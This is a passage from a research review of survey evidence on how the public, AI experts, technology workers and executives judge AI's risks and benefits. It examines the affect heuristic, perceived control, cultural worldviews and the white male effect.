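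Most of the gap between the two groups' overall verdicts comes from perceived benefit. With the academics' weights, differences in perceived benefit account for about 0.13 of the gap and differences in perceived risk for about 0.03. With the public's weights, the figures are about 0.14 and 0.06. The Just Capital and UCL surveys also had wider gaps over what AI is good for than over its dangers. The Aachen gap in perceived risk is larger than expected from those surveys, but it affects the overall verdict less because both groups give risk less weight than benefit.

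The close match in the first calculation is partly luck. The academics' equation has a smaller weight on risk but also a lower starting point (−0.101 instead of −0.036), and these differences cancel out near the public's averages but not for somebody who sees a great deal of risk. A person with a risk rating of 0.8 and a benefit rating of −0.2 would value AI at −0.38 by the academics' equation and −0.47 by the public's. Weighting could therefore matter in arguments with the most alarmed people, even though it explains almost nothing about the averages.

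Whether the groups weigh risk differently is also less certain than the paper suggests. As evidence, Brauner and colleagues cite a combined equation with an added term for group membership. That term shows whether academics and the public give different value ratings when they see the same risk and benefit, but it doesn't test whether the weights differ. Comparing the weights directly is more informative. The two groups' weights on risk are about two and a half standard errors apart, which would be unusual if the true weights were equal. The difference in their weights on benefit could easily be due to chance.

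The result changes again in the paper's appendix, where the team averaged the ratings for each scenario instead of for each person. The weights on risk are almost the same, at −0.483 for academics and −0.504 for the public, while benefit counts a little more for academics (0.795 compared with 0.710). Willis and colleagues drew the same distinction between comparing people and comparing scenarios in their reply to Sjöberg. Academics who find AI riskier than their colleagues do are only slightly more negative about it. But when academics compare one use of AI with another, risk counts against it about as heavily as it does for the public, so an academic who is relaxed about AI in general can still object strongly to a particular use.

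The two groups also largely agree about which uses are better or worse. Across the 71 scenarios, their average value ratings correlated at 0.86.

### One overall feeling, or two judgments

Members of the public who saw more risk in AI usually saw less benefit in it. The correlation between the two was −0.64 among the public and only −0.30 among academics. An obvious explanation is the affect heuristic, the tendency to let one overall feeling set both judgments. Most people know little about the details of AI and fall back on whether they like it, while academics know enough to judge its risks and benefits separately.

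The public saw risk in AI creating many jobs, in AI improving relationships (33, compared with −31 for academics) and in AI explaining its decisions (11, compared with −51). It isn't obvious why an AI system that explains its decisions would be dangerous, so these participants may have been rating AI in general and paying little attention to the individual statements.

Brauner and colleagues did not test whether an overall feeling is the only thing connecting risk and benefit, but their published correlations allow a rough test. If it were, the correlation between risk and benefit would equal the product of each one's correlation with that feeling. The value rating, which runs from negative to positive, is a reasonable stand-in for the feeling.

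| | Risk and value | Benefit and value | Product | Actual correlation of risk and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing academics | −0.42 | 0.71 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Comparing members of the public | −0.75 | 0.87 | −0.65 | −0.64 |
| Comparing scenarios, academics' ratings | −0.75 | 0.90 | −0.68 | −0.53 |
| Comparing scenarios, public's ratings | −0.80 | 0.90 | −0.72 | −0.52 |

In the comparisons between people, the prediction is almost exactly right for both academics and the public. The main difference is that academics' overall attitude toward AI is less closely related to how risky they find it, so an academic can more easily see serious risks and still like the technology.

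The prediction fails in the comparisons between scenarios. The actual correlations are weaker than the products, so among scenarios people like equally, the riskier ones tend to be more useful. We would expect this pattern if people set risk against benefit, and a single feeling can't produce it. The correlations of −0.53 and −0.52 can also be explained without psychology, because a list that includes both the destruction of humanity and better health will have some items that are dangerous and useless and others that are safe and useful.

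The affect heuristic therefore explains fairly well why some people are more negative about AI than others, but less well why they like some uses more than others. The first result could also come from how people filled in the survey. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper about the same 1,100 Germans, describes the scales as running from low-risk to high-risk, from useful to useless and from positive to negative. If they appeared that way on the screen, anyone who kept clicking towards the right would have rated every scenario as risky, useless and bad, whatever they felt about AI. Members of a paid panel seem more likely to do this than academics answering a colleague's invitation, which would make the public's correlation stronger. The paper on academics gives the opposite order for two of the scales in one passage,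 so it is unclear what participants saw.

Researchers could give randomly chosen people information about AI's benefits alone and see whether they then rated its risks lower, a result that careless clicking could not produce. Efendic and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on nuclear power and other technologies.

Brauner and colleagues instead favor the explanation that academics give risk less weight because they are familiar with AI. That is possible, but people who were never much bothered by the risks may also be more likely to go into AI research. Academics who thought the scenarios more likely also tended to rate AI more positively (a correlation of 0.39), which fits either explanation. Among the public there was practically no such relationship (0.04).

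### Dread without a dread scale

Brauner and colleagues say they build on the psychometric paradigm, but they used none of the nine scales from the 1978 study. They didn't ask whether AI was new, how well scientists understood it or whether people dreaded it. Their results therefore can't show where AI falls relative to nuclear power and X-rays on the map of dread and the unknown.

The scenarios give only indirect evidence of what makes AI feel risky. If catastrophe and death were what made it feel risky, the destruction of humanity should have had one of the highest risk ratings. The public gave it a 42, not far above the average of 35 for all scenarios and below the 58 it gave to AI making decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal. It gave even higher ratings to AI determining warfare (66), administering justice (65) and making political decisions (63). In these scenarios AI has power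 over people who may have no say, which is closer to the uncontrollable and involuntary side of dread than to its catastrophic side. The evidence is weak, though, because the rating for extinction also reflects how unlikely people thought it was, and probably some careless answers.

Research on other hazards gives some reason to treat the two sides of dread separately. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed nine psychometric scales and found that catastrophe, fatality and the feeling of dread consistently belonged to one factor, while lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate factor for half of the hazards. If AI is like those hazards, two groups could have the same dread score for different reasons, one because it fears mass death and the other because it feels it has no choice.

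## How much control each group thinks it has

Most Americans say they have little or no control over AI in their own lives, and nearly half of AI experts say the same. The experts feel somewhat more in control, but the difference is too small to explain why they expect so much more good from the technology. Executives have real power over how their own companies use AI, and many are confident in their safeguards. Nobody seems to have asked them whether this makes them calmer about the systems other companies build.

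### AI experts and the American public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys of 5,410 U.S. adults and 1,013 AI experts. The adults came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. The experts lived in the United States, had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, and confirmed that their work or research related to AI. Some of the conferences were about business, policy, social science or ethics, so an "AI expert" here could be someone who has never built an AI system. Pew weighted the public's answers to match the population but had no reliable figures for weighting the experts' answers, so these represent only the experts who responded.

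The table also draws on two chapters of the same report, McClain and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence in daily life* and Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025).

| 2024 | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives | 59% | 46% |
| Have a great deal or quite a bit of control | 14% | 23% |
| Would like more control | 55% | 57% |
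| Are comfortable with the control they have | 19% | 38% |
| Have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally more than harm them | 24% | 76% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
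| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |

Among people with an opinion, about 74% of the public and 60% of the experts wanted more control. The shares are similar when everyone is counted, because 26% of the public weren't sure what they wanted, compared with 4% of the experts.

The experts' greater sense of control can explain only a small part of their optimism. The share who felt they had at least some control was 13 points higher among experts than among the public. Even if everybody with at least some control expected to benefit from AI and nobody else did, the experts would be only 13 points more likely to expect a personal benefit, and the actual gap was 52 points. Finer differences in control, which Pew's broad categories miss, could explain more of the gap, but only if they were very large.

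Gender explains little of the gap either. Men were more optimistic than women in both groups, and the published breakdowns imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If men and women were weighted equally, the share of experts who expect to benefit personally would fall from 76% to about 73%.

As in the British and German comparisons, the groups disagreed more about the benefits of AI than about several of its harms. Jobs were an exception, with experts less concerned. This doesn't seem to be because they think technical work is safe, since about half of each group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for software engineers.

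Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by the university's institute for human-centered AI, overstates the gap between experts and the public. According to its summary, the two groups disagree on almost everything about AI's future except that it will hurt elections and personal relationships. But most of the comparison reuses Pew's 2024 data, in which the groups also gave similar answers about bias, inaccurate information and the companies developing AI.

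### Avoiding AI is different from preventing harm

Pew's question about personal control covers only part of perceived control, which also includes trust in other people to prevent harm. An airline passenger has no control over the plane but may have great confidence in the pilot. Likewise, people who can't avoid AI may trust that its developers have made it safe, and people who can avoid it may still fear its effects on everyone else. Pew's question is closer to the "voluntariness" scale in the 1978 study of 30 hazards.

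Pew's questions about companies and the government come closer to measuring trust in the people in charge. More than half of each group lacked confidence in companies, and more than half lacked confidence in the government. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, asked "Who's supposed to do it then?" when she discussed this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit.

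Experts' trust in companies depends on where they work. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government. Their sense of personal control was also similar, with 47% of university experts and 46% of company experts saying they had little or none. Company experts may trust companies more because they know more about the safeguards, or because they judge their own employers generously.

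In the AI Impacts survey, company and university researchers gave the same median estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If trusting the people in charge made AI seem much less dangerous, the company researchers' estimate should have been lower. This counts against the control explanation, although the two surveys covered different people. People can apparently trust their industry more than outsiders do without thinking the worst outcome is less likely.

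### How the public's answers have changed

Pew has since asked the public several of its questions again. The next table combines the 2024 figures with results from three Pew reports: *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. A dash means none of these reports gives a figure for that year.

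| US adults | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives | 59% | 57% | – |
| Would like more control | 55% | 61% | – |
| Have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | – | 67% |
| Have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | – | 59% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 52% |

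The share of Americans who wanted more control rose, though Americans did not feel they had lost any. Most of the increase probably came from people who had been unsure, because their share fell from 26% to 21%, while the share who were comfortable fell only from 19% to 17%.

Trust changed little overall but a lot within each party. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%, most likely because the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. Distrust of companies also rose among Democrats (59% to 65%) and fell among Republicans (60% to 53%), leaving the total unchanged. People's confidence that someone trustworthy is in charge can evidently change for reasons that have little to do with AI.

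Surveys also differ on how much Americans trust their government to regulate AI. In a spring 2025 Ipsos survey reported by Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans trusted it to do so responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average across countries was 54%. In a Pew survey from the same spring, 44% of Americans trusted the US to regulate AI effectively and 47% didn't.

Differences between countries fit the control explanation better than the American results do. People in Southeast Asian countries were the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it (81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia). But these countries differ from the United States in many other ways, and a general confidence in institutions or in the future could explain both the optimism and the trust.

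Sjöberg's work suggests another test, since people rate a risk to themselves lower than the risk to others mainly when they think they can protect themselves. In February 2026, 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. The gap of nine points is modest, as it should be if most people feel they have little control. Pew's published figures don't show whether the gap was larger among those who felt more in control, which would be a much better test. (The 31% doesn't mean that people had become less worried since 2024, when 43% thought AI was more likely to harm than benefit them. The newer question also let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal.)

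Many people who say they have little control are probably right. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of Americans said they had little or no say over whether a healthcare provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more (*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 2026). Patients can ask questions or change doctors, but hospital and clinic managers choose the software. Managers who say they have control over it are probably right too. Executives and the public can therefore perceive different levels of control without either group being mistaken.

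### Managers, skill and luck

Research suggests that managers may feel in control of things they don't control. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) compared how executives think about risk with decision theory, in which people weigh every possible outcome by its probability. They concluded that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates. Managers pay more attention to how much they could lose than to how likely the loss is, and their choices depend heavily on which performance targets they are watching.

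Managers also distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. A roulette player has to accept the odds, but a manager who takes a business risk expects to improve them afterwards by gathering information, supervising the work and changing course when something goes wrong. On this view, if a project starts with an estimated 20% chance of failing, good management will lower that chance.

This is often a sensible way to think, because management can change the odds. It becomes a mistake when people apply it to outcomes they can't influence. The psychologist Ellen Langer named this mistake the illusion of control in 1975. In one experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others received one at random. When later asked what price they would sell it for, people who had chosen their ticket wanted nearly $9 on average, and the others wanted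 about $2. Choosing a ticket didn't improve its chances, but it resembled decisions in which skill matters.

The illusion of control is easy to detect in a lottery because the odds are known. It is harder to detect in an executive who feels confident about a company's AI system, because nobody knows the odds that the system will cause serious harm, and the company's safeguards do affect those odds. The executive's confidence is an illusion only to the extent that it exceeds what the safeguards achieve, so showing an illusion requires evidence about both the confidence and the safeguards.

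### Checking executives' confidence in their safeguards

The consultancy EY has come closest to collecting both kinds of evidence. In 2025 it ran two surveys, each of 975 top managers in 21 countries. EY sells advice on managing AI, so it benefits if companies conclude that their safeguards are inadequate and that better ones would pay for themselves. According to Insurance Journal's *Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (2025), the second survey covered only organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and every respondent had some responsibility for AI, so the managers don't represent business in general.

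Frontier Enterprise's *90% of leaders eye agentic AI, only half understand the risks* reports that in the first survey, from March and April 2025, 71% said they had moderate to strong controls protecting their AI systems from threats such as unauthorized access, corruption or theft. But EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) reports that only a third of companies have responsible controls for their current AI models. According to EY, quoted in Euronews (2025), many leaders in companies that had fully integrated AI had "misplaced confidence" in their practices.

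These results are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they appear. A company could have protection against theft and intrusion and still lack most other kinds of safeguards. EY's phrase also covered both the strength of the companies' practices and how well those practices matched consumers' concerns. An executive can misjudge those concerns and still be right that a safeguard works.

The second survey, from the summer of 2025, tested what executives knew. On average, only 12% correctly identified the appropriate controls for five AI-related risks, according to Outsourcing Today's *Organizations advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes*. EY decided which answers were correct, and the sample covered 11 management roles, some of which may not require such knowledge. A chief executive can run a safe company without knowing how each safeguard works. Still, the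 result suggests that much of executives' confidence comes from trust in their specialists and suppliers, and that they may have difficulty noticing when that trust is mistaken.

In the same survey, 99% of the organizations reported losing money because of AI-related risks, and 64% reported losing more than $1 million (EY, 2025). The companies had adopted an average of seven out of ten responsible-AI measures, but these safeguards didn't prevent every problem. For companies of this size, though, $1 million is less than 0.1% of annual revenue, so an executive could report such a loss and still be right that the company has its AI under control. And because almost every company had lost money, a loss doesn't distinguish the well-protected companies from the rest.

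To demonstrate an illusion of control, researchers would have to compare each executive's confidence with the same company's later record, preferably as judged by outside inspectors. If the most confident executives' companies had no fewer incidents than the others, their confidence would be unfounded. EY's headline figures instead compare two group averages, both based on what managers said about their own companies. They support the modest conclusion that many executives know less about AI safeguards than their confidence suggests.

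Not all executives are confident, either. In Deloitte's 2026 survey of chief financial officers, fewer than half were fully confident in their governance of AI. EY found that chief executives were more concerned about AI risks than other top managers were. Chief executives have the most authority over their companies, so we would expect them to be less concerned if having control made people calmer. They may worry more because they will take the blame if something goes wrong.

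### Where an executive's control ends

The head of an insurance company can decide whether AI handles claims, which decisions a person has to check and when to switch the system off. But apart from changing suppliers, the executive has almost no influence over what the developers of the most capable AI systems build, how thoroughly they test it or how quickly they release it. Confidence about claims handling might make the executive calmer about the developers' decisions too, much as choosing a ticket made Langer's office workers more hopeful about a draw they couldn't affect.

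No survey has measured this directly. Pew asked about personal control but didn't report executives separately, while EY asked respondents about their own organizations. The claim that confidence in a company's safeguards leads to a low estimate of the danger from AI in general is an inference from research on other hazards.

The other evidence on executives is mixed. In Just Capital's first survey, they were less likely than the public to rank loss of control among the two worst safety risks, as we would expect if their confidence extended to this risk. But they were about as likely as the public to be highly concerned about AI safety overall.

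March and Shapira's findings suggest a different explanation for why executives rarely bring up the larger dangers. Managers who attend mostly to their performance targets may neglect a risk that affects none of those targets, whether or not they feel in control of it. If so, their concern should rise when somebody asks about the danger directly, whereas a general feeling of control should keep them calm even then. Attention explains the 2023 Yale poll slightly better, since 42% of the chief executives agreed when asked that AI could destroy humanity, although the majority did not.

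## Cultural worldviews among the public and technology workers

In a 2021 survey, technology workers liked AI much more than the American public did, although they were less individualist and more egalitarian. Cultural theory predicts that people with those worldviews would like AI less. Worldviews and related values were better at explaining why members of the public disagree about regulating AI. Hardly anyone has measured the worldviews of executives.

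### Engineers and the public before ChatGPT

For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students in computing in April and May 2021, about eighteen months before ChatGPT's release. The students were taking an online degree at Georgia Tech and had just finished a graduate course in AI. About 64% worked in computing but not specifically in AI, and 12% worked directly in AI. The paper calls the students experts, but most were engineers with some training in AI, a group that surveys of published researchers miss.

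Respondents read a definition of AI whose examples included spotting skin cancer, blocking spam and predicting what people will buy. They then said whether AI would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". They also answered these five questions about particular uses, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The survey had no question about how dangerous AI is, so it measures risk perception only indirectly.

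The survey also measured four values. It measured individualism and egalitarianism with four items each from Kahan's worldview scales. The risk aversion measure covered everyday risks, and the techno-skepticism measure covered distrust of new technology, with items such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". The scores are standardized, so a gap of 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

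| Average score | Public | Technology workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.06 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| Egalitarianism | −0.05 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Techno-skepticism | 0.06 | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| Risk aversion | 0.03 | −0.24 | −0.27 |

Each of the four gaps is unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups overlap a great deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student would be more individualist than a randomly chosen member of the public about a third of the time.

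### What the values explain

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions estimated together. They specified in advance which variables could influence which others. Both values and traits such as age, income and political orientation could influence perceived benefit, and all of these could influence support for using, managing and regulating AI. Individualism, for example, could affect support directly, or indirectly by making AI seem more useful. A computer then found the strengths of these influences that best reproduced the correlations in the data.

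The next table compares the full model with one that has no arrows from the four values to any of the five answers, to show how much those arrows contribute.

| Share of variation explained | Full model | Without arrows from values |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefit to oneself | 27% | 13% |
| Perceived benefit to society | 26% | 11% |
| Support for using AI | 47% | 46% |
| Support for careful management | 24% | 9% |
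| Support for government regulation | 20% | 8% |

Values appear to matter a lot for support for regulation. They also influence support for use, although they appear to have almost no effect on it, because people's answers about benefit already reflect their values. Perceived benefit strongly predicted support for use and stayed in the smaller model, so deleting the arrows from values did not remove their influence. In the full model, about half of the combined effect of values and personal traits on support for use ran through perceived benefit.

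The figures for use are also the least reliable. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues instead removed perceived benefit as a direct predictor of support, the model explained 77% of the variation in support for use, up from 47%. Removing a predictor shouldn't normally make a model explain more. They advise caution about the 47% because the model fit this part of the data poorly.

The same deletion lowered the result for regulation only from 20% to 19%. People who expected to gain from AI were therefore about as willing to see it regulated as otherwise similar people who did not expect to gain. This is evidence against the idea that people oppose regulating AI because they like it.

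It is less clear how much of the drop from 20% to 8% is due to worldview. Kahan's individualism scale includes items about government, so it already partly measures opposition to regulation. The question about careful management avoids that problem because it doesn't mention the government, and values mattered about as much there. But the smaller model removed all four values at once, and techno-skepticism may account for most of their effect. Somebody who thinks technology has become dangerous and unmanageable will naturally want AI managed carefully. That belief is close to an opinion about AI, and we can infer little from it about how that person thinks society should be organized.

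The direction of the arrows is also an assumption, since other sets of arrows could fit the same data equally well. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about values before mentioning AI, which kept the AI questions from influencing those answers, but worrying about AI may already have made some people techno-skeptics.

### Egalitarians who liked AI

Individualists supported AI more than other people did, as they do other technologies. Egalitarians usually distrust new technology, but in this survey they also tended to see more benefit in AI and to support its use. More risk-averse people also supported AI more, although they usually support new technology less.

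O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated decisions would weaken unfair hierarchies. For example, a lender's software might have seemed to them less prejudiced than a bank manager. This explanation is plausible for 2021, when AI developers were already worried about biased systems but the public may have heard less about them, as the later Aachen survey also suggests.

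The wording of the questions may also have contributed. In pilot surveys, Kahan's scales gave unreliable results when they mixed items worded in opposite directions, so the final survey used only items where agreement meant more individualism or more egalitarianism. People who tend to agree with any survey statement would score high on both, and would probably also agree that AI should be used. Individualism and egalitarianism were much less opposed among the public than among the students, and most of that difference disappeared once the researchers dropped inattentive respondents. Dropping them changed the main results little, so careless agreement can't fully explain those results, but attentive respondents can also tend to agree with survey statements.

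Egalitarianism predicted more support for autonomous weapons among the public but less among the students. The students had presumably heard more about the campaigns against such weapons, so worldviews may not determine what people think of a technology until they know its possible consequences.

### Why the engineers were keener

On five-point scales, the students rated AI's benefit to themselves 1.04 points higher than the public did, its benefit to society 0.82 points higher and their support for its use 1.17 points higher. The groups differed by only 0.02 points on government regulation, and the students were slightly more in favor of careful management. Most later surveys also found a wide gap in views of AI's benefits and a narrow gap in views on caution.

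Worldviews explain little of the wide gap in support for AI between the students and the public. Individualism and risk aversion were associated with more support, and the students scored lower on both, which would predict less support among them. They were more egalitarian, which would predict more support, but only by a quarter of a standard deviation. The remaining worldview is techno-skepticism, but saying that engineers support AI because they like technology is nearly circular. The students were also younger, richer, better educated and more often male than the public, and each of these was associated with more support. The student sample was too small for the full model, so nobody has worked out how much each difference contributes.

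Another possible explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion that suits them and then find reasons for it. If technology workers view AI favorably because their careers depend on it, they should be most positive about its profitable uses. The students rated the benefit to society of self-driving cars 1.29 points higher than the public did, and that of automating work 0.76 points higher. But they rated recommendation systems, which choose the news, social media posts and products people see, 0.16 points lower, although the technology industry has a large commercial interest in them.

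O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call the evidence mixed but lean towards the view that the students' background matters more than their profession. Recommendation systems are a good counterexample to the commercial explanation, since even a gap of zero would have been surprising if commercial interest were the main influence. However, individual workers may not share their industry's commercial interest. Only about one in eight students worked directly in AI, and someone who writes software for a hospital gains nothing from a social network's recommendations. A stronger test would compare engineers whose pay depends on a particular use of AI with equally knowledgeable engineers whose pay does not.

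### Four kinds of worry in 2024

ChatGPT has since made AI part of ordinary life, so worldviews might play a different role in newer data. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) analysed the answers of 5,255 Americans to Pew's August 2024 survey. It used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. Six of the questions used were about specific worries, such as impersonation and job losses, and three were about excitement, trust and regulation.

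| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "extremely concerned" about all six worries |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "very concerned" about all six |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "somewhat concerned" about all six |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | no dominant answer; most excited about AI |

Rafe and colleagues describe these groups as different kinds of people rather than points along one scale. But the first three differ mainly in how high their ratings were, and each group's ratings varied little from one worry to another. Some of the difference between them could come from habit, since some people pick the end of any scale.

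The paper also presents its results as evidence for cultural theory. People in the most alarmed group were also more worried about driving hazards, including speeding, drunk drivers and phone use at the wheel. Rafe and colleagues argue that an underlying worldview links both sets of fears. However, the Pew survey had no worldview scale, so they inferred this from the pattern of answers, and that pattern doesn't fit the theory well. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people fear selectively, but people who worry more about everything from biased algorithms to drunk drivers may just be more anxious in general.

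Political views, which are at least related to worldview, did little to predict who was alarmed. Other things being equal, Republicans had 20% higher odds than Democrats of being in Extreme Alarm rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists, but each step towards conservatism on a five-point scale lowered those odds by 10%. For a conservative Republican compared with a liberal Democrat, two steps apart, these effects nearly cancel (1.20 × 0.90² ≈ 0.97). Party, ideology, age, sex, race, income and the other background traits together had a pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 would mean they didn't help predict a person's group at all.

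This doesn't contradict the 2021 result, because party and ideology are only rough measures of worldview and the earlier study's strongest findings were about regulation. But if worldviews had strongly shaped how worried Americans were in 2024, their level of worry should have differed somewhat by party or ideology.

### The parties since then

A political divide may have opened more recently. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found the two parties almost equally concerned in June 2025. Democrats were less worried than Republicans in earlier Pew surveys, according to Tech Brew (2025), and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues likewise found conservatives more hesitant about using AI in 2021. But in September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found Democrats far more likely than Republicans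 to call the risks very serious. The table also includes a question about trust from Pew's March 2025 survey and one about work from an Axios-Harris poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported in May.

| View | Date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 54% | 36% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
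| Expect AI to harm their career opportunities and wages | May 2026 | 32% | 40% |
| Consider the risks of AI very serious | September 2026 | 29% | 53% |

The questions differ, so the growing gap isn't a proper trend. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI without considering its risks very serious.

Other polls from the same autumn found much more agreement. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the worry as crossing party lines and adds that few people thought either party better at handling AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican advantage on that question in a New York Times/Siena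 poll. Hardly anyone would oppose keeping AI under human control, though, so people can agree on that goal and still differ widely over how urgent the danger is.

Worldviews are supposed to be stable, so if Democrats really went from being less worried about AI than Republicans to more worried within a few years, worldview is unlikely to be the whole reason. Party loyalty is a simpler explanation. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and his supporters and opponents may be responding to his position. Similarly, when the presidency changed parties, so did the higher level of trust in the government's ability to regulate AI.

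A defender of cultural theory could reply that people now associate AI with different things. An egalitarian might have pictured a fairer loan decision in 2021 and a giant company's data center in 2026. Egalitarians would then have good reason to turn against AI without changing their worldview, and the positive effect of egalitarianism in 2021 may since have shrunk or reversed. To separate the two explanations, a survey would have to compare people in the same party who have different worldviews.

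### Founders who want taxes but not rules

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, found that technology company founders only partly fit executives' reputation as individualists who want the government to leave them alone. In February 2017 they surveyed founders and chief executives drawn at random from a database of technology companies, and their analysis included 603 American citizens or residents. Most were millionaires, and 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016.

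When asked to choose among four positions, 60% of the founders said the government should tax the wealthy to fund social programs but should not tightly regulate business. Only 35% of major Democratic donors, 21% of Republican donors and 30% of millionaires in the general public chose that position. The founders supported universal healthcare and higher taxes on people like themselves, but 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers.

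Self-interest doesn't seem to fully explain the founders' opposition to regulation, even though regulation threatens their companies. To test this explanation, Broockman and colleagues asked a random half of the founders whether it was fair for Uber to raise its prices when demand is high, and 93% said yes. They asked the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday, and 96% said yes, although the founders had no stake in flowers and most of the public called it unfair. The founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance and oil, and the difference was hardly any larger for drones, self-driving cars and internet data.

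Students, who had no companies to protect, gave similar answers. At Stanford, 57% of computer science majors chose the combination of redistribution and light regulation, compared with 39% of biology majors. This suggests that the technology industry attracts people who already believe in markets, although the students may have been thinking of their future careers. Broockman accepted in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business that self-interest explains at least some of the founders' views, but the experiments suggest that it doesn't explain all of them.

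These founders would be hard to place on Kahan's scales because their dislike of regulation is individualist, but their support for redistribution is closer to the communitarian and egalitarian ends. A single average score could put them in the middle and hide both opinions.

If founders think the same way about AI, they may oppose regulating it even when they consider it dangerous, so opposition to regulation would be poor evidence that an executive sees little risk. But the results may not apply to executives in general. In Just Capital's January 2026 survey, executives from a range of industries wanted stricter oversight of AI than the public did. Founders' politics may also have changed since 2017.

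### The white male effect

Chief executives of large American companies are mostly white men, a group that worries less than others about many hazards. Earlier researchers had named this pattern the white male effect. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) tried to explain it with a survey of 1,800 people. Education was an unlikely cause, because equally educated people still differed by sex and race in how much they worried. Women and men differed even among scientists who specialize in assessing risk.

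Kahan and colleagues found that the whole effect came from a minority of white men who were both individualist and in favor of hierarchy. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, says they make up less than a sixth of the population. Once the analysis accounted for their extreme skepticism, white men in general were no less worried than anyone else.

The proposed cause is identity-protective cognition, a form of motivated reasoning in which people reject claims that threaten the standing of their group. According to Kahan and colleagues, men with this outlook gain status from positions of authority in commerce and industry, so they have a strong motive to doubt claims that industry is dangerous. Under this theory, they should worry more than others about the dangers of regulation when it threatens their position.

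The theory predicts that executives who are individualist and favor hierarchy will dismiss warnings about AI, particularly warnings that blame companies, while egalitarian executives in similar jobs will not. If money alone explained executives' views, both groups would be expected to dismiss the warnings.

The evidence on AI so far shows a clearer difference between men and women than between races. In Rafe and colleagues' analysis, men had about twice the odds of women of being in the least worried group rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists. Black Americans had 40% higher odds than white Americans of being in the most alarmed group, which fits the white male effect. But Hispanic Americans had 64% higher odds than white Americans of being in the least worried group, which doesn't fit. Rafe and colleagues did not test whether white men differed from other men.

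Kahan's explanation also fails for the technology workers of 2021. Of those students, 81% were men but only 41% were white, and they were less individualist and more egalitarian than the public. Broockman's founders are also unlikely to fit the explanation, since they scored low on authoritarianism and racial resentment. Something other than defending a traditional hierarchy must explain both groups' enthusiasm for technology or markets. The heads of older, larger companies might fit the explanation better, but they might just as easily resemble the founders.

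No prominent survey has measured executives' worldviews and their attitudes to AI together. Yale, Just Capital and the Conference Board asked about AI but published nothing on worldviews, and Broockman and colleagues measured political values without asking about the risks of AI. The short versions of Kahan's two scales have only twelve items in total, so adding them to an existing survey would be inexpensive. If Just Capital included them in its next wave, it could compare executives with members of the public who share their worldview. About 100 executives would be too few to divide into four cultural types, so Just Capital would need to combine several waves or recruit a larger sample.

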